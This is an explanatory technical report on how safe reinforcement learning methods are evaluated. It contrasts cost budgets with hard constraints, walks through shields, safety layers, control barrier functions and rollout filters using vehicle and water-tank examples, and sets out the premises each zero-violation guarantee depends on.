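# How zero-violation safety methods are evaluated: shields, safety layers and control barrier functions

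## Constraint budgets and constraints that must never be broken

In safe reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error while keeping to limits on its behaviour. Researchers mostly set these limits in one of two ways. Some give the agent a budget of violations that it must stay within on average. Others allow no violations, and usually add a component between the agent and the machine to override unsafe commands. Both groups count violations when they test their agents, so readers can't tell from a count of zero which kind of limit was used.

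### A vehicle and a wall

In a simple example, a vehicle has to reach a parking line just in front of a wall as fast as possible. Its *state* is its distance from the wall and its speed. Several times a second, the agent controlling it picks an *action*, some amount of throttle or brake. Training changes the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns states into actions (or into probabilities of actions). At each step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is higher the better the task is going. One drive from start to finish is an *episode*. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

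A second number, the *cost*, measures safety. The environment assigns a cost to each *violation*, usually 1. A violation is a time step at which the vehicle is in a state, or takes an action, that the constraint forbids. In this example the constraint forbids touching the wall, so at a cost of 1 per violation, a vehicle that scrapes along the wall for forty steps has a total cost of 40.

### The two problems

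A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a limit on cost to the search for reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, r the reward, c the cost, and 𝔼 the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. The number d is the *cost budget*. Many papers also shrink later terms by a discount factor. A *budget-constrained agent* is one trained to maximise reward within such a budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint and counts this one among the most popular. The survey attributes this popularity to convenience, since total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward and an algorithm can therefore combine the two into one sum with a multiplier.

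A *hard constraint* must hold at every step of every episode. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write it with a failure set F, the set of states that the system must never enter:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,s_t\notin F\ \text{for every } t\,\big]=1$$

Reward is still an average in this second problem. Safety no longer is.

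### What an average lets through

Suppose the budget is d = 1. A vehicle that brushes the wall for exactly one step on every drive has an average cost of 1, so it meets the budget. A vehicle that drives perfectly ninety-nine times, then hits the wall on the hundredth drive and grinds along it for a hundred steps, has the same average cost. Both satisfy the constraint equally well, though nobody would be indifferent between them.

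Costs also average out within a single episode. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that low early costs can offset high later ones, so a policy that meets its budget when measured from the start may behave unacceptably after certain histories. The average usually covers starting positions too, so low costs for a vehicle that starts far from the wall can offset high costs for one that starts close to it.

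*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show how much damage can vary between episodes when a budget limits only the average. An agent has two moves. Going left earns a unit of reward, does a unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while going right ends the episode. With an expected-damage budget of 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, so the average damage is exactly 5. But the number of left moves follows a geometric distribution, so one episode in six has no damage and about 13 per cent have eleven units or more. The paper compares this with a budget of 5 that must hold with probability one. The agent then has to remember how much damage it has done, and it goes left five times, then right, in every episode. Setting this second kind of budget to zero gives a hard constraint,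 which the paper describes as the harshest case.

Budgets are still appropriate in some cases. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for hard constraints in *SB-TRPO*, but grant that an average is the right thing to limit when cost stands for battery charge or wear. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) adds cases where the agent is only exploring in simulation, or where the system can recover from a violation, such as a slight overshoot in speed. Budgets become a problem when the cost stands for a collision. Wagner and colleagues object to the customary budget of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is "acceptable". They also argue that a positive budget confuses the designer's goal with a setting the designer tunes to make training work.

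### Shrinking the budget to zero

The two problems coincide when the budget is zero. Wachi and colleagues relate the formulations using the standard inequality that the probability of at least one violation in an episode is never greater than the expected number of violations. If each violation has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, a budget of d therefore caps the share of episodes with any violation at d. The cap is zero for d = 0 and one episode in a hundred for d = 0.01. For d = 25 the cap is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1.

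A policy whose expected cost is exactly zero has zero probability of violating the constraint, because cost is never negative and one episode therefore cannot offset the cost of another. Wagner and colleagues use this step to replace "never any cost" with "expected cost equal to zero", which lets them apply ordinary budget-based algorithms. Conversely, a policy that with probability one never incurs a cost has an expected cost of zero. Oh and colleagues accordingly call the hard-constraint problem a limiting class of constrained Markov decision processes, with the ordinary unconstrained problem (an infinite budget) at the opposite limit.

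When the budget d is zero, keeping within the budget and never breaking the constraint are the same problem, but an algorithm designed to solve it may still not reach zero cost. It has to estimate the expected cost from a finite number of episodes and change the policy a little at a time. Wagner and colleagues report that existing methods, when given a zero budget, tend either to keep violating the constraint or to become so cautious that they hardly do the task. They prove that their own method converges to zero cost, but only for an idealised update on a finite set of states, and only where a zero-cost policy exists. The version they run has a weaker guarantee of local improvement. An agent trained with d = 0 therefore still has to be tested for violations.

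### Soft, probabilistic and hard claims

Authors usually sort safety claims into three grades. The conditions in the table below follow *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021). The descriptions of what each grade means during and after training follow *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022).

| Grade | Condition | During training | After training |
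|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | The objective penalises violations, or expected total cost stays at or below d | Nothing; the agent may try any action in any state | Usually a safer policy, but without a formal guarantee |
| Probabilistic | The constraint holds at each step with at least a stated probability p | Unsafe actions can slip through occasionally | The same |
| Hard | The constraint holds at every step | No violation, provided the model is right | No violation, provided the model is right |

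The constrained Markov decision process falls in the soft grade because its budget, though a definite upper limit, applies to an average. Wachi and colleagues list several algorithms with a proven guarantee after convergence and a few whose guarantee also covers training, but these guarantees limit only the average.

In the middle grade, the strength of a guarantee depends heavily on whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole horizon. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each step. If a constraint holds at each step with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, an episode of 1,000 steps has only about a 37 per cent chance of being free of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires the system to stay in the safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a far stronger requirement at the same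 probability.

Hard constraints must hold during training as well as deployment. This is their main attraction on a real robot, because an agent trained with a constraint budget typically learns to avoid collisions by having some. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that designers often enforce hard constraints with an external *safety filter*, a component between the policy and the system that checks each proposed action and alters or forbids unsafe ones. This report covers three families of filter: shields, action-projection safety layers and control barrier functions.

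A filter must predict an action's effects before the system carries it out, so it needs a model. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover all the safety-relevant behavior the real system might show, and say that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. These methods therefore offer a *conditional guarantee*, a proof that no violation occurs if stated assumptions about the model, sensing and starting state hold. Researchers often narrow the specification too. In driving, many prove only that the vehicle will not *cause* a collision, and leave out collisions that other road users make inevitable.

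The safety grade a method receives can even depend on how much the reviewer is willing to assume. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues proposed a safety layer that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists it under constraints that hold with probability one, during training and after it, while Krasowski and colleagues' survey lists it under probabilistic approaches. Presumably the two groups differ over how far to trust the model the layer relies on.

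### States that are already lost

The definition of safety used so far, that a state contains no violation, includes states from which a violation is unavoidable. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid doing so. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one.

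For the vehicle and the wall, school physics draws the line. With speed v and maximum braking b, the vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it can avoid the wall only if its distance x satisfies

$$x \ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 80 km/h (about 22 m/s) and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 31 metres to stop. If an obstacle is any closer than that, the car cannot stop in time, even at 30 metres, where a passenger would notice nothing wrong.

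The states that satisfy the inequality form an *invariant safe set*, meaning that none of them is a violation and each has some action that keeps the system in the set. Safety can then be proved one step at a time. If the vehicle starts in the set and the filter allows only actions whose every possible outcome lies in the set, the vehicle is still in the set after the first step, and the same argument applies to every later step. The proof does not cover a vehicle that starts outside the set.

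One system can have many such sets. A rule that always leaves twice the stopping distance also defines one, and it is just as safe but forbids a lot of harmless driving. The largest possible set, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the viability kernel, contains every state from which some action can still keep the system safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) treats disturbances in the same way, except that safety must hold against every disturbance the designer has allowed for. The set's boundary depends on physical conditions. If a wet road halves the available braking, the stopping distance at 80 km/h grows to about 62 metres, and a filter that still assumes a dry road will allow actions that lead to unrecoverable states.

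The cost count stays at zero until the crash, so an episode that ends with the vehicle 20 metres from the wall at 80 km/h has a recorded cost of zero. Even a provably safe method can end an episode in this state, because the definition that Krasowski and colleagues use for fixed-length episodes requires only that the last state contain no violation, not that a safe action still exist in it.

### Avoiding violations and being unable to commit them

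An early experiment, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), compared simulated cars with and without a shield as they learned to drive clockwise round a block without hitting the walls. The shielded car never crashed. The unshielded car was penalised for each crash and improved steadily, but it was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Oh and colleagues found much the same in 2025 on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. Across five training runs per task, agents behind their stricter filter committed no violations while learning, whereas agents without a filter did, though less often as training went on. Wagner and colleagues require zero cost only from the finished policy. They exclude violations during training because they assume that it takes place in simulation or under controlled conditions.

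Training under a constraint budget and filtering an agent's actions can both produce zero violations, but the resulting policies may have little in common. In the filtered setting that Oh and colleagues analyse, reward depends on the action carried out after filtering. Suppose one policy proposes full throttle towards a wall and the filter brakes instead, while another policy proposes the same braking itself. Both policies receive the same reward and zero cost, so training doesn't favour either. A budget-constrained agent with no filter would hit the wall if it proposed full throttle. A count of zero violations therefore doesn't show whether an agent has learned to avoid violations or a filter has prevented them.

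## What shields, safety layers and barrier functions assume in order to promise zero

The versions of shields, safety layers and control barrier functions (CBFs) that have a hard guarantee all rely on the same short proof. They differ mainly in how they compute what the proof needs.

### The proof they share

Krasowski and colleagues describe a filter by a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the filter has verified action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may equal 1 only if every state that the action could lead to is free of violations and has at least one verified action of its own. By the same induction as for invariant safe sets, if the system starts in a state with a verified action and the filter passes on only verified actions, every state the system reaches until the episode ends is free of violations.

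This argument doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so Oh and colleagues state their version for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm might produce. If the check rejects a harmless action, the agent loses some performance but the proof still holds. Approving even one action that could do harm invalidates the proof.

The argument depends on a safe starting state and a filter that can detect which state the system is in. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the filter can observe the full state with bounded precision. The argument depends most on the list of "every state that the action could lead to", which the filter takes from its model.

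The check is also defined circularly, since an action passes only if the next state has actions that pass. Each family resolves this differently. A shield computes in advance which actions pass in every state, a CBF starts from a formula for an invariant safe set, and a rollout filter simulates forward until it reaches a state already known to be safe.

For the vehicle and the wall, the formula follows from the stopping distance. Let D be the distance to the wall in metres, v the speed in metres per second, and 4 m/s² the braking that the designer assumes. The stopping distance is v²/8, so the margin left over is

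$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{8}$$

The vehicle can still stop as long as h is zero or more. At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 12.5 m. A filter can let the agent hold its speed at 20 m, where h is 7.5, but at 12.5 m it has to apply full braking whatever the agent proposes. From there the speed falls so that v² always equals 8D, which keeps h at exactly zero, and after 2.5 seconds the vehicle comes to rest at the wall with nothing to spare. (This counts D = 0 as still allowed. A real designer would measure D to a line some way in front of the wall.)

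### Shields: solving a game in advance

The designer of a shield writes a finite model of the system and a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* uses a hot-water tank as an example. The tank must never run dry or reach its capacity of 100 litres, and the inflow valve must keep each new setting for three seconds to limit wear. In the model, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. Neither the model nor the specification includes the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn to reduce.

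The computation then has four steps.

1. A program translates the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that keeps track of what matters from the past (such as how long ago the valve opened) and enters an error state once the system breaks the specification.
2. It combines this automaton with the model into a game. In each round the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the shield answers with an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
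3. It computes the *winning region*, the set of game states from which the shield can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with all non-error states and deletes any state in which some move of the environment leaves the shield without a safe answer. It repeats this until nothing more drops out.
4. While the agent runs, the shield follows the current game state and allows an action only if the action leads back into the winning region.

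For the tank, the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because an opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and none out. Starting from 93 litres, the tank reaches 99 at most, but starting from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away.

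A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it would lead out of the winning region. The replacement is either a fixed safe action or, if the agent has ranked several actions, the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that was trained without it.

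Both versions have a correctness theorem, which guarantees that the system can break the specification only after it has done something the model rules out. The theorem holds because the game counts every such departure from the model as a win for the shield. If the tank springs a leak that the model doesn't include and loses 3 litres a second, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the water level. A tester can log the departure if the observations contradict the model, because the model's automaton then enters its error state.

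A second theorem is that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far would give that action a real chance of leading to a violation. But "as little as possible" is relative to the model. If the true inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it.

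### Shields that accept some risk

Planning for the worst case isn't always practical. If any step might fail with some small probability, a shield that insists on certainty may have no action left to allow. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a software library that computes shields from a Markov decision process with explicit transition probabilities. It gives each action a risk:

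$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\cdot V_{h-1}(s')$$

Here h is the number of steps the shield looks ahead (not the barrier function), P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V is the lowest probability any policy could achieve of reaching an unsafe state in the remaining h − 1 steps. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. The library's sample configuration sets h to 15 and δ to 0.05.

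Such a shield guarantees neither zero violations nor a violation rate of 5 per cent. Each action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield lets it take another 5 per cent risk at the next step. An agent that takes twenty independent risks of that size in one episode has a 64 per cent chance of at least one violation. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones, however risky they are. A tester therefore needs to know how often this happened as well as the value of δ.

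Setting δ to zero doesn't fully fix this if the shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, because an action can carry no risk for 15 steps and still make a violation certain at the twentieth. Pranger and Könighofer offer another way to get a worst-case guarantee, by replacing random transitions with an opponent's choices. If the designer replaces every random transition, each risk is either 0 or 1, and the shield is again of the older kind.

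Two of the remaining premises are easy to overlook because they concern code. The first is that the user has correctly written the function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. A mistake there makes the shield look up the wrong state. The second is that the numerical solver is accurate enough. Solvers approach these probabilities step by step, and one that stops too early can understate a risk. Pranger and Könighofer therefore added algorithms for games between several players that they describe as sound, so that the computed shield has the guarantee given by the theory.

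### Safety layers: the nearest action that passes

Shields suit a short list of possible actions. A robot arm or a throttle has a continuous range, and there a safety layer can look for the allowed action closest to the one the agent proposed:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

If φ is a verified check of the kind that Krasowski and colleagues define, the induction proof applies without change, because the layer outputs only verified actions. Choosing the nearest one does not affect the proof. In their experiments, they compute an invariant safe set beforehand and check that every state the action could lead to lies inside it. The guarantee thus comes from the set, and projection only enforces it.

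The best-known safety layer works without any such set. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a method for machines such as cooling systems, whose operators have plenty of logged data but no trustworthy equations. Their layer watches one or more safety signals, such as a temperature or a distance to an obstacle, each of which has to stay below a limit C. A small neural network g, trained on single steps from random behaviour, predicts how strongly the action will move the signal:

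$$\bar c(s')\ \approx\ \bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$$

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the nearest action that keeps the *predicted* signal within its limit has a closed formula:

$$a^{*}=a-\lambda\, g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a ball at position 0.88 must stay below 0.90, with g = 0.1 and a proposed action of 0.5. The predicted position is 0.93, which is 0.03 too far. The formula gives λ = 3 and reduces the action to 0.2, which brings the predicted position to exactly 0.90.

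The paper's only proposition is that this formula solves the projection problem if a solution exists and at most one constraint is active at a time. It does not establish that the system stays safe. That would also require the prediction to be accurate, or wrong by less than a known margin, and a guarantee that a system within the limit now can stay within it later. On the second requirement, Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring safety at every state may be intractable in general, because some actions have long-term effects. They restrict their claim to physical systems in which a correction over one or a few steps is enough.

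A one-step check works badly for the vehicle approaching the wall. At 10 m/s and ten decisions a second, the vehicle travels a metre between decisions, and full braking shortens that by only 2 centimetres. A layer that only predicts the next distance would allow full speed until the wall was about a metre away, although stopping takes 12.5 metres. The designer can hide the problem by tightening the limit, but at this speed the extra margin has to be as long as the stopping distance. It is better to check h instead of D, because h already accounts for speed.

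Dalal and colleagues added margins to their safety layer. In the two ball tasks, the layer started correcting at 0.1 from the edge of a region one unit wide. In the two spaceship tasks, where the agent controls thrust and the craft has inertia, it started at 0.05 from the walls. They trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer, none of the ten training runs on any of the four simulated tasks had a violation, whereas the same learning algorithm without it had many, even with penalties for approaching the boundary.

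These results are good for 2018, but they are empirical, and no theorem supports them. Low prediction error also may not be a reliable sign that such a layer is safe. When the training data came from episodes that each repeated a single random action, the network predicted more accurately but the layer protected the agent less well. Dalal and colleagues concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the error.

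Later work has treated the fixed network as a weakness. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of safe-learning methods for simulated driving, keeps the projection but trains the linear model alongside the policy, because an improving policy starts to visit states that the original data did not cover. Dalal and colleagues had tried continued training on their own tasks and found no benefit. Retraining may well improve the predictions, but it doesn't provide a theorem that guarantees zero violations.

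### Control barrier functions: a limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The quantity h in the braking example is a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define the idea for systems whose equations have the form

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u$$

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the action. Engineers call such a system *control-affine*: the action may be multiplied by something that depends on the state, but it may not appear squared or inside a sine. The safe set contains all states with h(x) ≥ 0, and h counts as a CBF if every state has some available action for which

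$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

The function α is zero at zero and increases with h. Far inside the safe set, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so the margin h may shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, and on the boundary h may not decrease at all.

Earlier methods required that h never decrease anywhere. They were equally safe but far too strict, because a vehicle could never use up any of its spare distance. Nagumo's theorem, from the 1940s, had shown that whether a system stays in a set depends only on its behavior at the boundary. The modern condition agrees with Nagumo's at the boundary and also gives the filter a rule for slowing the system's approach to it.

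For the vehicle, u is the acceleration, with a lower limit of −4 m/s². The margin changes at the rate ḣ = −v − (v/4)u. If the designer chooses α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

$$u\ \le\ -4+\frac{4kh}{v}$$

With k = 1 per second, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s may hold its speed until it is 22.5 m from the wall. At 20 m it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 12.5 m at the full 4 m/s². With k = 10 per second, it may hold its speed until 13.5 m and then has to brake hard. Both settings give the same safety guarantee, so α determines only how the filter intervenes and how much of the safe behaviour it allows.

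To choose the action, the filter solves a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints, which a computer can solve many times a second:

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\,\|u-u_{\text{agent}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

This is another projection onto the nearest permitted action. The safety theorem in Ames and colleagues then says that a system starting in the safe set stays there, if h is a CBF, if the slope of h is nowhere zero on the boundary, and if the resulting controller changes smoothly enough with the state. (The technical term is Lipschitz continuous, and it excludes sudden jumps.)

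Finding a valid h is usually the hard part. For the vehicle, the distance D doesn't work as h. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so at high speed near the wall no action can satisfy the condition. The formula with v²/8 works because it includes the speed and assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. For a system with many state variables, nobody can derive such a formula from school physics. Reachability methods compute the largest invariant safe set by solving an equation over the whole state space, but the work on a grid of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Neural networks can approximate the solution for much larger systems (Oh et al.), but the validity of h is then an empirical claim unless someone verifies the network.

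Ames and colleagues' basic quadratic program assumes that any action is available, and they treat limited actuators separately. In its full form, the theorem also guarantees that a system pushed out of the safe set by noise or a modelling error will return to it. This guarantee can fail when actuators are limited. Inside the safe set, the vehicle always has a permitted action, since full braking keeps h constant. But 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, h is −2.5, and raising it would take more than the vehicle's maximum braking of 4 m/s², so the vehicle cannot return to the safe set.

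#### Between two decisions

The theorem also assumes that the action can change continuously, but a computer holds each action until its next decision. Even with a correct model of the vehicle, this delay can cause a collision. For example, a crude filter might start full braking when h reaches zero and make ten decisions a second. If the vehicle is at 12.51 m when the filter makes a decision, h is still slightly positive, so the filter allows another tenth of a second at 10 m/s. It then brakes from 11.51 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 2.8 m/s. With a hundred decisions a second, the impact speed is still about 0.8 m/s.

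One cure is to apply the condition to the next decision point instead of the present rate of change. A *discrete-time* CBF requires h at the next step to be at least ρ times its present value, for some ρ between 0 and 1, so that after k steps h is at least ρᵏ times its starting value and never becomes negative at a decision point. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, looked at what happens if a designer keeps the simpler continuous-time filter and just runs it in steps of length Δt. For the simplest possible system, in which the action sets the velocity directly, and for states that stay within a bounded region, they prove that

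$$h_k\ \ge\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h_0-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t}$$

where α is now a constant, αΔt is at most 1, and μ measures the error from treating h as a straight line over one step. The last term vanishes as the steps become shorter. Yang and colleagues regard steps of 0.01 seconds or less as typically short enough for their simulations. For any actual step length, though, the bound allows h to fall slightly below zero, so a promise of zero violations needs a safety margin at least as large as that last term. The bound also covers only the decision points themselves, and a very brief violation could in principle fall between two of them.

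#### Slack variables

Sometimes the quadratic program has no solution, for example because two constraints conflict or the system has reached a state the designer did not expect. The controller must still output something, so engineers often add a *slack variable* σ, which allows a constraint to be violated by that amount but penalizes the violation.

The safety guarantee depends on which constraint gets the slack. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives it to the performance goal. Its adaptive cruise control tries to reach a set speed but gives up that speed if a slower car is in the way. The constraint on distance stays hard, so the slack does not affect the safety theorem.

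Slack on the safety constraint is another matter:

$$\min_{u,\ \sigma\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|u-u_{\text{agent}}\|^2+\tfrac{p}{2}\,\sigma^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))-\sigma$$

This program always has a solution. At 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, with a large penalty p, it returns full braking and a positive σ. The solver reports no error, and the vehicle hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. Full braking is the best available action there, so the slack does not cause the crash. But the theorem requires the original condition to hold at every moment, so it stops applying as soon as σ is above zero.

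Slack can also reduce safety when the constraint could be met without it. Suppose the vehicle is at 12.5 m and 10 m/s, where full braking still works, the agent proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s², and p is 10. The optimal solution is to brake at 3.9 m/s² instead of 4 and accept a little slack, which gives up some safety to stay closer to the proposed acceleration. A higher penalty shrinks the difference but doesn't remove it. A paper that reports zero violations from a CBF with slack on its safety constraint should therefore also report the largest σ. If σ was ever positive, the zero is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

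### Rollout filters: keeping an escape plan

A *rollout* or *predictive* filter works without a formula for the whole safe set. Its designer supplies a fallback policy, such as braking fully, and a small terminal set, such as standing still, in which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. At each decision, the filter simulates the agent's proposed action for one step and the fallback after that. If the simulated path contains no violation and ends in the terminal set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback.

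The induction here is over plans. Whenever the filter approves an action, it also has a complete plan for what follows. If it approves no new action at the next decision, the rest of that plan is still valid and ends in the terminal set, where the system can stay. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 13.6 m from a wall, and the filter makes ten decisions a second. The vehicle may hold its speed for one more step, because it can still stop from 12.6 m. At 12.6 m, the filter rejects another step at that speed and brakes, and the vehicle stops 10 cm from the wall.

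The argument fails without the terminal set. Suppose a filter simulates only 1.5 seconds ahead and checks only for collisions. A vehicle 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s travels 10.5 m while braking, so the simulation ends with the vehicle 1.5 m from the wall and still moving at 4 m/s. It needs 2 m to stop from that speed, so the filter has approved a state from which a collision was already unavoidable.

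Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, combine rollouts with barrier functions. They simulate the fallback from each state and calculate a margin, which is the lower of the safety function's minimum along the path and the terminal-set function's value at the end. States with a margin of at least zero form a safe set that is invariant even under actuator limits, because the fallback uses only available actions. Since a computer can check the simulated path only at separate instants, they subtract a correction equal to half the time between checks, multiplied by the state's maximum rate of change and the safety function's steepest slope. For a vehicle with a top speed of 10 m/s and a check every tenth of a second, the correction is about half a metre.

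A cautious fallback tends to give a small safe set. Rabiee and Safari enlarge it by training a neural network as an additional fallback, and demonstrate this on a simulated inverted pendulum. Even an untrained network can only add safe states to the set, because the filter simulates the network's plans like any others and ignores those that fail. The safety guarantee still depends on the simulator being correct.

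#### When the model is learned

If the filter's model is estimated from data, the guarantee usually becomes probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) considers all models within an estimated error band around the best guess. Its filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal for which the fallback would keep expected future cost below a threshold even under the worst of these models. The system then stays in safe states for K steps with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the true system lies inside the error band, which is highly probable but not certain.

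Curi and colleagues also explain that they stop at K steps because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. A system disturbed by such noise at every step will eventually leave any bounded safe set, however good its controller. A hard guarantee over unlimited time therefore requires assuming that disturbances never exceed some stated size, and no number of successful tests can prove that assumption.

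The same kind of filter can also enforce a cost budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds the cost already incurred in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its proposed action and then hands over to a fallback policy. If the total reaches the budget d, the fallback takes over immediately. With a well-calibrated model, every training episode satisfies the constraint with probability 1 − δ. So a method that uses a filter doesn't necessarily aim for zero violations.

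### The premises and how each could fail

In the table, the first three premises apply to every filter with a hard guarantee. The rest belong to one family each.

| Family | Guarantee if the premises hold | Premise | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hard filters | No violation at any step | The episode starts in a state with a verified action | An episode that starts at 10 m/s less than 12.5 m from the wall |
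| | | The filter knows the current state to within a stated error | A sensor reading that is wrong by more than the stated error |
| | | The system carries out the filter's action on time | A logged command that differs from the executed one, or arrives late |
| Shield | The system never breaks the specification | The finite model allows everything the system can do | One observed transition that the model rules out |
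| | | The specification covers the harm in question | An accident during a run that satisfies the specification |
| Probabilistic shield | Each allowed action has a risk of at most δ if the safest behaviour follows; not zero violations | The transition probabilities are right | Observed frequencies that differ clearly from the model's |
| | | Some action always meets the threshold | A step at which the shield falls back on the least risky action |
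| Projection onto a verified set | No violation at any step | The set is invariant under every disturbance in the model, and the model covers the real system | A state in the set from which every available action may lead out |
| Learned one-step safety layer | None | The prediction error is smaller than the margin | A step at which the signal exceeds its prediction by more than the margin |
| | | Correcting the next step is enough | A state within the limits from which no sequence of actions avoids a violation |
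| | | At most one constraint is active | A corner in which two constraints need correction at once |
| Control barrier function | The state stays where h ≥ 0 | h is valid within the actuator limits | A state with h ≥ 0 in which no available action meets the condition |
| | | The dynamics are control-affine and known | A margin that shrinks faster than the equations predict |
| | | The program has a solution without slack on safety | A solver failure, or a step with σ above zero |
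| | | Decisions come often enough | A negative h at or between decision points |
| Rollout filter | No violation at any step | The fallback performs as it does in simulation | A real run of the fallback that violates the constraint or misses the terminal set |
| | | The fallback can hold the system in the terminal set | A system that leaves the terminal set under the fallback |
| Filter with a learned model | No violation for K steps with probability of at least 1 − δ | The true system lies within the model's error band | Transitions that fall outside the band more often than its confidence level allows |

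## How agents with a cost budget are scored

An agent with a cost budget has no filter, so it doesn't depend on the premises in the table above, but it also has no proof of safety. Researchers evaluate it by running it in simulation and adding up the costs.

### The standard scores

Most papers report the average total cost per episode. For a test of N episodes this is

$$\hat J_C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t c(s_t^i,a_t^i)$$

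and the agent passes if the result is no higher than its cost budget d. (Many papers call d the cost limit or threshold.) The usual budget on Safety-Gymnasium tasks is 25. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, gave simulated robots jobs such as driving to a series of goals or pushing a box to them, with a cost for entering a hazardous area, hitting a pillar, or touching a fragile vase. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, a library of safe-learning algorithms, set a target of 25 for such tasks and for others in which a walking robot has to obey a speed limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a much faster suite that runs on graphics processors, kept the same budget for all eight of their tasks.

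Dividing an agent's average cost by its budget d gives the *normalised cost*, which is 1 when the average cost equals the budget. Researchers use it to combine results from tasks with different budgets.

The score can differ from what the formal constraint measures, because the constraint usually discounts later costs, while the scores in CRAX are undiscounted sums. CRAX trains with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a violation at step 500 adds less than a hundredth as much to the discounted sum as one at the start.

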